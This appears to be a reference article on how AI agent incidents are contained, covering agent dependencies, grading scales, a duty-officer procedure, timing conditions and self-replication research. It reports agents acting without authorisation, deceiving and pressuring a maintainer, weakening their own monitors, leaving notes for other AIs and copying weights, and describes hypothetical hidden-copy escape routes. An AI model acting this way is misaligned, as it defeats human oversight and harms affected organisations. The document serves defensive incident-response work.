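# Which AI incidents a single operator can contain, and which need coordinated external restrictions

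## What it means to contain an AI incident

Containing an AI incident means stopping an AI system that is acting outside its limits from continuing or spreading. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from computer security, where response teams have dealt with intruders and malicious software for decades. AI containment became a separate subject once companies began to run AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that act on computers by themselves (writing files, running code, filling in forms) over many steps and with little supervision. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. That count comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar by the chief operating officer of the security company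 Mitiga, who thinks the real number is probably above 80.

When an agent is doing something it should not, the first candidate to stop it is the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system and can issue commands to the machines it runs on. The operator is often the developer that trained the model, but a firm that downloads a published model and runs it on rented servers is also an operator. Whether the operator can stop the agent alone depends on what keeps the agent running and who controls each of those things.

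### What a running agent depends on

Joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, as summarised by the law firm Reed Smith, describes an agent as a language model with its own inputs, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and outputs. Those are the software parts. Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) starts with physical needs and lists five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system: datacentres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He argues that a system acting across the whole world would need all five, though some of them alone could sustain it in one place or region. For the agents that companies run today, six dependencies matter most.

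| Dependency | What it is | Who can usually withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of numbers that constitutes a trained model; whoever holds a copy and enough computing power can run it | The developer, for copies on its own systems; nobody, once the developer has published them |
| Inference | Running a trained model to produce output; an agent cannot choose a new action without it | The developer or the company that hosts the model |
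| Computing hardware | The servers and processors that do the work | The operator if it owns them, otherwise the cloud provider |
| Network access | The connection to other machines | The operator at its own boundary, network operators beyond it |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system | The issuer, which may be an outside service |
| Power | Electricity for the machines | The site's owner for one building, grid companies for a region |

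Governments seldom hold any of these for an agent that a company runs, so their role is to ask or order the organisations that hold them to act. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate an emergency containment if needed.

The natural way to contain an agent is to cut off its inference. If the agent runs on the operator's own model service, switching that service off leaves it unable to decide anything. This doesn't undo what the agent has already set going, such as a scheduled script or a file on a public site. It also doesn't help if a copy of the weights is running somewhere else. This is why three US agencies advised operators in October 2026 to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights or running inference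 unmonitored, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.

It is unclear how likely such copying is. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described at least one laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been led to believe were its own code and weights to new servers. They also judged that models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing. The report dates from February 2026, before the incidents of that summer, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

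Credentials are a more everyday problem. Robert Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list every credential an AI system holds, including execution roles, keys to other programs, service accounts, and tokens that let one service act for another. These credentials generally work from any machine, so they remain valid after the agent's process ends, and anything else that has a copy can keep using them. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also said that isolating one host may not stop an agent, because it can use many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

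Power is at the other extreme. Cutting the electricity stops an AI system no matter who holds the weights or the keys, but it also stops everything else on the same supply. Gruetzemacher orders his five dependencies roughly by how much collateral damage shutting them down would cause, from datacentres (the least) to power (the most).

### The stages of a response

Gruetzemacher divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery, and splits response into containment and neutralisation. He matches these stages to NIST's 2012 guide for computer security incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced that guide, but the stages are still useful.

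Responders detect an incident when they notice that something is wrong, and verify it by confirming that the problem is real and finding out how far it extends. Verification matters even when an agent is moving fast, because responders who don't grasp an incident's scope may suspend whole systems needlessly, as Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns. Containment then stops the incident from continuing or spreading, without necessarily removing its cause. Neutralisation removes the cause, so that responders can lift the containment without the incident starting again. Recovery brings the affected systems back into service.

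A small invented case shows the difference between containment and neutralisation. An agent on a company's test server has found a password to an outside storage service and left a script that restarts it every night. The operator contains the incident by disconnecting the server from the network, so the agent can no longer reach anything. If the operator reconnects the server with the script and password still in place, the agent will be active again by the next morning. To neutralise the incident, the operator has to delete the script, get the storage service to cancel the password, and check whether the agent left anything else behind.

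Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before neutralisation puts responders back where they started. How hard neutralisation is depends on the cause. If several agents have fallen into a harmful pattern of coordination, switching off the channel they coordinate through may be enough. In the most extreme case he imagines, a system has hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the authorities relax their measures. He concedes that such a system would run very slowly. The only sure remedy he offers is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely, which he doubts anyone would choose unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

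All of this assumes that people have time to act. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, and NIST's report on the workshop concluded that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. One answer is the circuit breaker, a stop that engineers prepare in advance to trigger automatically at a set threshold and reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall rapidly, and nuclear plants have an equivalent that shuts down the reactor when a safety reading goes out of range. A circuit breaker only contains the incident, so someone still has to find out why it tripped.

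### Control incidents and loss of control

Two terms for AI systems acting outside their limits are easy to confuse but differ greatly in severity. The milder one, "SI control incident", comes from guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents. SI stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov.

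The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator imposed these measures to define the task or to maintain human oversight. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, notes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent moving physical machinery, contacting outside parties or making financial transactions without authorisation.

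The word "uninstructed" limits the definition to actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it. The agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. They treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model, built to misbehave on a hidden signal, in the same way.

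The exclusion has a sensible basis, because an agent that departs from its mandate unprompted is a different engineering problem from one that a criminal has hijacked. But the two are hard to tell apart during an incident. A specialist at BeyondTrust, an identity-security vendor, argued in a sponsored article that Lebanon24 summarised in Arabic that investigators at that point have an identity, its permissions and a log of actions, but usually don't know the agent's intent. The vendor has an interest in treating identity as central, though the observation seems right. The exclusion hardly matters for containment, because a hijacked agent needs the same inference, network and keys as one that departs from its mandate unprompted. It matters after containment, because repairing a hijacked agent leaves the attacker free to try again.

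Loss of control is the more serious term. Bengio and colleagues define it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as one or more AI systems running "outside of anyone's control", where people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition: human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

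The stricter definition is more useful for deciding about containment. Under the RAND wording, many control incidents might qualify as loss of control, and the term would no longer distinguish the cases that call for exceptional measures. Somani and colleagues themselves found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and a loose definition makes such thresholds harder to set.

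A control incident is defined by what the agent did, whereas loss of control depends on what people can still do about it. The word "anyone's" matters in the second definition because an agent that its operator can no longer control may still be running on a cloud provider's servers, with a key that another company can cancel. This would not count as loss of control, since those companies could still intervene.

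Bengio and colleagues think that real loss of control would require systems that can evade oversight, carry out long plans and frustrate countermeasures, along with a propensity to use those abilities harmfully and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they saw early signs of the abilities, mostly in laboratories, but nothing at the level required. The laboratory part of that judgement now looks dated, because in incidents disclosed since July agents reached real organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. Still, TechRadar's list of victims includes no case of a system that nobody could switch off.

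Bengio and colleagues count it as loss of control when a system undermines human control because a person designed or told it to. The October guidance would count that behavior as instructed, so a catastrophe that began with a malicious order could be a loss of control without ever having been a control incident.

### Three levels of response

Most practical decisions fall between the two terms, where responses come at three levels. Local containment is action one operator takes alone on systems it controls, such as stopping the agent's process, closing its network connection or cancelling the keys the operator issued. Targeted outside action is a specific step by a named outside organisation, such as a software library removing a malicious file or a cloud company closing one account. Coordinated restriction limits computing, networks or other shared infrastructure across many organisations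 at once.

The middle level is this reference's own distinction. Gruetzemacher grades containment from local measures (Class 0) through significant infrastructure restrictions (Class 1) to widespread emergency shutdown (Class 2). Class 0 covers events that developers can stop without external assistance. He expects the containment needed to increase sharply above Class 0, because an incident too big for one datacentre would probably involve many coordinating agents or scattered copies. A stolen key to another company's system falls between Class 0 and Class 1. The operator cannot cancel the key, so local measures won't be enough, but a single call to the issuer might be, without anyone having to restrict infrastructure.

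Such cases appear to be common. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, according to one vendor executive's count in TechRadar. The exact share deserves some caution, because it is a single count and his company sells security to the kind of organisation that becomes a victim. According to the same article, the October guidance calls for operators to revoke only credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves the rest to their issuers.

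The level of containment an incident needs depends on its spread as well as its severity. Severity is how much harm an incident has done or could do; spread is how many systems, organisations and countries it has reached. An agent that wipes a company's main database has done severe harm, but the company may be able to stop it in a minute by cutting off one server. If an agent has copied its weights to rented machines in three countries, its operator can no longer stop it alone, even if it hasn't hurt anybody yet.

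## Grading an incident by severity and spread

Responders grade an incident to choose a first response before they fully understand what has happened. At least five groups have published scales that could be used for AI agents. Gruetzemacher's scale is the best starting point because it is the only one that attaches containment measures to each grade, but it is hard to use during an incident.

### Gruetzemacher's classes and matrices

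Gruetzemacher first asks whether people can regain control. If they can't, he sees no use for a response plan and turns to prevention. If they can, but only at extreme cost, he separates adversarial incidents from accidental ones and then assigns a class.

In an adversarial incident, the AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how they have built, connected or come to rely on AI systems. His examples include agents that interact too fast for anyone to supervise, and agents that compete automatically for electricity or money until none is left. He recommends circuit breakers for accidental incidents, because these should stop once somebody breaks the connection that drives them, and step-by-step escalation for adversarial ones, because an adversary adapts to whatever responders do.

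| Class | What the incident merits | Measures if adversarial | Measures if accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most trivial restrictions on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using another AI against the first | Automatic kill switches, sealed test environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency control of computing |
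| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

Gruetzemacher intends the responses to differ by roughly an order of magnitude from one class to the next. He expects Class 2 measures to harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, so he reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose control over its own affairs.

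He describes incidents in more detail with two four-cell matrices. Both have an axis for entrenchment, meaning how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure. The other axis of the adversarial matrix is strategic capability.

| Adversarial incidents | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **High strategic capability** | Self-exfiltration window: a capable system has just gained independence but still relies on computers and networks that responders can identify | Rogue AI: a sophisticated, power-seeking system resists control, prepares for containment and may hold money or physical assets |
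| **Low strategic capability** | Nuisance rogue: a system resists shutdown and could do real harm, but lacks the ability or access to be hard to contain | Swarm: many unsophisticated agents copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices |

For accidental incidents, the other axis combines how fast events unfold with how tightly the systems are coupled. When systems are tightly coupled, a problem in one quickly spreads to the next.

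| Accidental incidents | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **High speed and coupling** | Cascade event: a failure or feedback loop runs through many agents faster than people can follow, like a sudden crash in a stock market | Emergent autonomous dynamics: AI systems across several kinds of infrastructure start to coordinate or reinforce each other, which resembles an attack but has no intent behind it |
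| **Low speed and coupling** | Sub-loss of control: oversight has weakened, but there is still a straightforward way to restore it | Slow capture: over years, organisations come to depend on AI while people lose the skills and institutions they need to oversee it |

The accidental matrix has a small inconsistency. Gruetzemacher describes a cascade as running through "loosely coupled" systems, yet places it at the high end of an axis that includes coupling. That placement seems to depend mostly on speed.

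The swarm in the adversarial matrix shows that an incident can be hard to stop even when no single agent is very capable. The self-exfiltration window shows that an incident can also change cells quickly. A system that relies on one identifiable server in the morning may have copies elsewhere by that night, so every grade needs a time next to it.

### Problems with the classes

Gruetzemacher adopts the strict definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but his example of Class 0 is an event that developers are "trivially able to arrest". This seems to contradict the definition, under which regaining control is extremely costly. The sub-loss of control cell has the same problem, since there is still a straightforward way to restore control.

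He says incidents in every class can be extremely costly, and gives an example that partly supports this. An agent in a datacentre creates and spreads malicious software that exploits many previously unknown security flaws. Staff notice and terminate the agent, so the containment is Class 0, but the damage may be large. But the definition concerns the cost of regaining control over the AI system, which was low here. The simplest fix is to apply the classes to control incidents in general and keep "loss of control" for the few that meet the definition.

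A more serious problem for responders is that Gruetzemacher grades incidents by the response they merit. Class 1, for example, means that an incident merits significant restrictions on infrastructure. Responders have to decide whether such restrictions are warranted before they can assign the class, so the class can't help them decide. Doctors grade a burn by its depth, which they can examine, and then use the grade to choose the treatment. The matrices are better because capability, speed and entrenchment are features of the incident itself. But Gruetzemacher sets no cut-off between high and low on any of them, and responders may find it very hard to judge the capability of a system that is hiding what it can do. He also proposes that the threshold for each class should roughly match the damage that the response measures for that class would cause, which helps governments plan more than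 it helps responders during an incident.

Gruetzemacher limits Class 0 to measures at a single facility and to events that need no outside help, but these two tests can conflict. If a company runs an agent across twelve of its own datacentres, an incident fails the single-facility test even though the company can stop every copy itself with one command. If a company instead rents two servers in one building and loses access to its account, the incident passes that test but needs outside help, because only the cloud provider can switch the servers off.

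Whether the operator needs help is the better test. Gruetzemacher's reason for setting the limit at one datacentre is plausible for a system that spread by itself, but companies routinely serve ordinary AI products from several sites. A company that rents all its servers can usually still stop its own programs through its customer account, so control of the machines matters more than ownership.

Recent incidents also fit poorly into the adversarial and accidental categories. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reviewed incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed that summer. It concluded that the agents seemed intent on finishing their tasks and had no broader goal. In one Anthropic test, the model Claude Mythos 5 had wrongly been told that it was in a simulation without internet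 access. It went through several steps to open an account at a public code library and published a package (a piece of reusable software) that ran on fifteen outside systems. In its reasoning, the model had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that the environment was staged.

The agent looked for a way round each obstacle, so closing one route might only have sent it to another, even though it was hardly trying to escape human control. During containment, whether an agent works around obstacles probably matters more than whether it means to defy responders. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he hasn't explained how to tell accidental incidents from adversarial ones when they are detected.

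### Scales that measure something else

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades events by two measures of their outcome, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting any harmful process it has already started.

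They derive three degrees from these measures:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. One of their examples is a coding agent that deleted an entire database after its user had told it to change nothing. Another is OpenAI's Operator, which bought a product when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
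- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss of control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate in dollars. Eight turned out to be bounded and four strict. They converted each estimated loss into a score with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

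A loss of $550 trillion scores 100, and a loss of $1 million scores about 41. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment for inflation. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

That boundary is rather arbitrary. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so the sample gives no reason to put the line at $1.4 billion rather than $5 billion. The same government assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an agent closed a port at a cost of $500 million, the incident could therefore be a national-level event by the government's standard and still count as a deviation. Stix and colleagues do say that none of their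 boundaries are exact.

The larger difficulty for responders is that every scenario on Stix and colleagues' graph has equal severity and persistence. Because the scenarios contained so little about persistence, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both measures, as they note in a footnote. The graph therefore can't show an event that is severe but easy to stop, or one that is mild but hard to stop, and these are the cases in which two measures would be most useful. Responders also rarely know the final cost of an incident while it is happening.

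In a web summary of the playbook, Apollo Research (2025) says that each degree calls for different legal obligations and operational responses, but doesn't list them. The playbook's practical advice is mostly about prevention, such as restricting where companies deploy an AI system and what it can access.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of coming threats. It proposes that governments and companies watch for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, drift in a model's behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation means that a model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. The indicators feed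 into six warning levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicator observed, even in research |
| 1, low | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
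| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

These levels describe the overall risk from AI systems, much as a national terrorism threat level (one of the models Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite) describes the risk of an attack somewhere in the country. They are meant to help policymakers see when to intervene, but no level has a set action attached. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, which is also a good question to ask about a single incident.

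The scale is harder to apply than the table suggests. The institute rated the incidents of summer 2026 Level 2. In the one it found most concerning, an agent in a UK AISI test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by inventing online identities and pressing the project's maintainer to approve it. It counted three indicators in this case: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. A reader going by the published wording might well choose Level 4.

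The institute chose Level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and shared one indicator. Level 2 also seems about right if the test is reversibility, because the maintainer refused the code and UK AISI found no evidence of harm. But two careful people could read the same table and end up two levels apart, which would be a serious problem if the level determined whom to call.

Japan AISI's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) grades the organisation rather than the incident, using two criteria. Observability is how well staff can follow an AI system's decisions, internal state and data flows in real time. Controllability is how well they can limit the effects of what it does. An organisation with both is in the ideal position, and one with neither is in an "unmanaged situation". Staff who can see a problem but can't intervene have limited control, while those who can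 intervene but can't see the cause are likely to shut down too much.

Organisations should use the quadrants mainly to prepare, by building up whichever ability they lack. During an incident, Japan AISI recommends stopping the smallest part of the system that contains the problem, such as one module or one outside connection. In one of its hypothetical cases, a production-planning agent reads a report with a hidden command in it and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. A prepared company blocks the order automatically and keeps everything else running, while an unprepared one notices after the goods have left.

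The agent makes the same mistake in both versions, but only the unprepared company loses its goods, so the severity of an incident depends partly on how prepared the operator is. Stopping as little as possible is good advice when staff know how far the problem has spread. When they don't, it is usually safer to stop more of the operator's own systems, because a wider stop may lose a few hours of work, while one that is too narrow may let the agent escape.

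*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating severity from spread. Its eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention include one for the severity of harm and one for whether it crosses borders. The possible results are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) and "discard". In the paper's trial on ten incidents, five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

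Their criterion for crossing borders is whether containment requires international coordination, which is circular in the same way as Gruetzemacher's. Two other parts of their design are more helpful to an operator. First, three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: the copying of model weights out of the developer's systems, the developer's loss of control, and assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Second, responders assess small incidents with a shared cause as a group. For example, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. Gomez and colleagues think a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the millions of images together rate 4 or 5.

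### Four incidents with separate grades

Severity and spread need separate grades because severity determines how urgently responders must act and how much disruption they should accept, while spread determines who has to act. In the four invented incidents below, "local" means that the operator controls everything the agent has reached.

| Incident | Severity | Spread | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
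| An agent at a town's waterworks raises the chlorine dose to a dangerous level. It runs on the waterworks' own server. | Severe | Local | Switch the pumps to manual control and correct the dose, then stop the agent |
| An agent has copied its weights to servers at four cloud companies in three countries and is locking hospitals out of their patient records. | Severe | Spread | Stop every copy the operator controls while colleagues call the four cloud companies and the national cybersecurity agencies |
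| A coding agent on a test server gives itself permission to read another team's files. It does nothing with them. | Minor | Local | Pause the agent, withdraw the permission and save the logs |
| An agent publishes a faulty package in a public code library. Four hundred companies in twenty countries install it, and their software runs slightly slower. | Minor | Spread | Stop the agent and ask the library to remove the package and warn the companies |

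At the waterworks, the order of the steps matters because if staff stop the agent first, the pumps may continue at the last setting it gave them. This is the second part of persistence as Stix and colleagues define it, a harmful process that continues without the AI system. The waterworks must also warn residents and the health authority, but it can contain the incident without them. In Gruetzemacher's scheme this would be Class 0, the same as the coding agent that looked at some files. The class correctly reflects who has to act, but it doesn't reflect that the waterworks incident could poison a town.

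The faulty package has reached far more organisations than the hospital attack, but the library can block new installations in a single step and each company can then remove its own copy, so there is no need to restrict a network. A scale that counted only countries or organisations would rank this incident far too high. The real package from the Anthropic test was online for about an hour, and fifteen systems ran it in that time, so even a minor incident of this kind warrants a quick phone call.

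Of the four incidents, only the hospital attack might require a coordinated restriction, and even then not as the first step. As long as responders can list every copy, the four cloud companies can close the accounts involved. There is a case for broader measures once the list is no longer complete. The incident would deserve a severe grade even if the copies had not yet attacked anyone, because the chance to remove them while they are few may not last.

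The response to the coding agent can wait until morning, provided that somebody checks whether other agents have also given themselves extra permissions. If ten agents built on the same model did so in the same week, the ten cases should count as one incident with a shared cause. That incident might be severe, especially if some of the agents work on more sensitive systems.

### A procedure for the duty officer

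The duty officer, the person on call when an alert arrives, has little information and perhaps ten minutes, so a useful procedure has to rely on facts they can check or reasonably guess.

1. **Write down what the agent has done**, when, on which systems and under which accounts. Mark guesses as guesses.
2. **Check for events that are severe from the start.** These are weights copied outside the operator's systems, an agent that the operator has tried and failed to stop, and help with a weapon that could cause mass casualties. Don't wait for evidence of harm.
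3. **Grade severity by what could happen next.** Take the worst harm that could plausibly follow within a day if nobody intervened. Grade the incident severe if that includes death or serious injury, the failure of an essential service, or major damage that nobody could undo. Otherwise grade it minor.
4. **Grade spread by making a list.** Write down every system the agent has reached or holds a credential for, and next to each one the organisation that can stop the agent there. If the operator can do so everywhere, the incident is local. If the list is incomplete, treat the incident as spread until somebody completes it.
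5. **Take the first response** for that combination of grades, starting with whatever is causing harm at the moment.
6. **Look for similar incidents** from recent weeks. If they share a cause, grade them together.
7. **Grade again** whenever a new system joins the list, and at least every half hour until the incident is contained.

When in doubt, the officer should choose the higher grade. If it proves too high, the operator has paused some work and made a few unnecessary calls, whereas a grade that is too low could mean missing the chance to act while the agent still depends on one server. This reasoning holds only for steps that are easy to reverse. Uncertainty about spread is a good reason to telephone a cloud provider but a poor reason to ask it to disconnect other customers.

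People will still argue over what counts as "severe" or "major", so operators should set numerical thresholds in advance where they can. Financial firms in the European Union already work this way. Gomez and colleagues describe the EU's rules for serious computer incidents, which include thresholds of 10% of users or 100,000 clients, 24 hours of disruption, two member states and €100,000 in losses. An AI company would need different figures, and its first attempt would probably be wrong in places. But it could correct them after each incident, and the duty officer wouldn't have to invent a threshold during one.

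## Checking whether one operator can still reach everything

The duty officer's list shows which systems an agent has reached. Before concluding that the operator can contain the incident alone, responders need to confirm five things:

1. The agent cannot reach its logs or the tools for stopping it.
2. Every running copy is on machines the operator commands.
3. No copy of the model weights has left those machines.
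4. The operator can cancel every credential the agent holds.
5. The agent has left nothing behind that could restart it or continue its work.

If any of these conditions fails, the operator needs someone else's help, though that may only be a phone call. All five must also hold until the agent has stopped, so responders need to consider time.

### The conditions for local containment

Responders should check the logs first, because every other check relies on them. An agent that can edit its logs can hide an outside connection or a stolen key, and one that can reach the shutdown tool may be able to disable it. Agents have already weakened their own monitors, according to the Mitiga executive's article in TechRadar. He advises companies to use the logs of whatever system the agent acted on, and to treat the agent's account of itself as a claim rather than as evidence. If the monitor is an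 AI model that reads the agent's output, the agent also has a way to influence it. According to Green in the National Law Review, the October guidance therefore advises operators to treat that output as a possible attack on the monitor, and to check key facts with people and with models from a different family.

A copy of the model runs wherever its output is produced, which may not be where the damage appears. If an agent's program has moved to an outside server but still sends its requests to the operator's model service, the operator can stop the agent by refusing those requests.

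Operators can also lose track of copies on their own machines. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents could be inside the company's own datacentre, where staff could switch them off in seconds if they knew about them. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop stressed the need for detailed records of deployed models, agents and identities. Responders can check such records against what is actually running.

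Losing the weights is the hardest failure to reverse, because whoever has them can keep starting new copies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that responders can't contain a spreading agent at a single point and have to disable every copy. But weights are large, which makes it relatively easy to rule out that they have left. Suppose a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the gateway carrying all outgoing traffic has recorded only 3 gigabytes since the agent started. Neither a full copy nor one compressed to a quarter of the size can have left by that route.

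An agent may hold far more credentials than its operator gave it. If it has read a settings file containing forty keys, responders should assume that it has all forty. For each credential, they need to know whether the operator's staff can cancel it now. A company can usually cancel a key to its own storage account, even if another firm runs the storage, but not a password that the agent took from a stranger's server. Some services accept a token until it expires, whatever the operator does, which is one reason to give agents credentials that last an hour rather than a year.

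Finally, an agent may leave something behind, such as a scheduled script, an extra user account or an altered backup. On the operator's own machines, the guidance's remedy is to rebuild affected systems from verified clean versions, which is more dependable than searching for every change. The operator has fewer options on machines it doesn't control. In UK AISI's tests of July 2026, agents placed instructions where they reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them, and left public notes for one another on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to CyberScoop. An operator may be able to delete such a note, but it can't undo what another company's system has done after reading it.

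An agent could also leave behind a different AI model. The Claude and GPT agents that Air and colleagues tested had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install a publicly available model on the target server instead. An operator whose weights are safe could therefore still face an outside system following its agent's instructions.

### The time condition

The five conditions may all hold when the alarm sounds and fail ten minutes later. Local containment works only if

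detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to the first outside foothold

Detection time runs from when the agent first exceeds its limits until a person or an automatic monitor notices. Decision time runs from then until somebody orders a stop, and stopping time runs from the order until the agent can no longer act. The time to the first foothold also starts when the agent first exceeds its limits. A foothold is anything outside the operator's control from which the agent could continue or return, such as a working copy, a script on another company's server or a usable password to someone else's system. A harmful action, such as sending an unauthorised email, doesn't necessarily create a foothold.

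Which stage the operator should speed up depends on the case. All the numbers below are invented.

| Minutes | Test cluster | Overnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 360 |
| Decision | 5 | 10 |
| Stopping | 40 | 20 |
| **Total response** | **50** | **390** |
| **First outside foothold** | **30** | **120** |
| Total if stopping took 1 minute | 11 (contained) | 371 (too late) |
| Total if detection took 1 minute | 46 (too late) | 31 (contained) |

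On the test cluster, a monitor raises the alarm quickly, but staff have to log in to two hundred machines one after another to stop them. The operator could contain this incident with a single command that stops every machine, but not with a better monitor. In the overnight run, nobody reads the alerts until morning, so even an instant decision and an instant stop would come four hours too late. Deciding and stopping together take 30 minutes, so an alert has to reach someone within 90 minutes.

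Real incidents have often looked more like the overnight run. AISI contained its July incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but by then agents in 10 of 122 test runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. A fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Google may have noticed the breach before confirming it. A tool that can stop agents in seconds doesn't help until someone notices the incident.

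Operators know least about the time to the first foothold. They can estimate it by running drills in a sealed environment, and lengthen it by restricting agents to a short list of approved network addresses. The experiments by Air and colleagues give a rough idea of how short it could be. In one, an agent produced three successive working copies on three outside servers in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The servers were easy targets, but other kinds of foothold need no copying. An operator that has to convene its senior managers before stopping an agent may well take longer than the agent needs to gain a foothold, so the duty officer should have the authority to order the stop.

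### Whether models can copy themselves

Researchers usually separate capability (whether a model could copy itself if it tried) from propensity (whether it would try). The evidence on capability has changed a lot in a short time.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models' ability to spread across the internet using RepliBench, which tests the skills this would require, such as passing identity checks and buying cloud computing. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. These two did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tests are simplified and a model would have to complete all the steps in sequence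 without anyone noticing.

Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in 2026. They told each agent to break into a server and set up a working AI model there, along with the software and instructions it needed to act as an agent. The openly released Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models, which can't access their own weights, copied Qwen's instead. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

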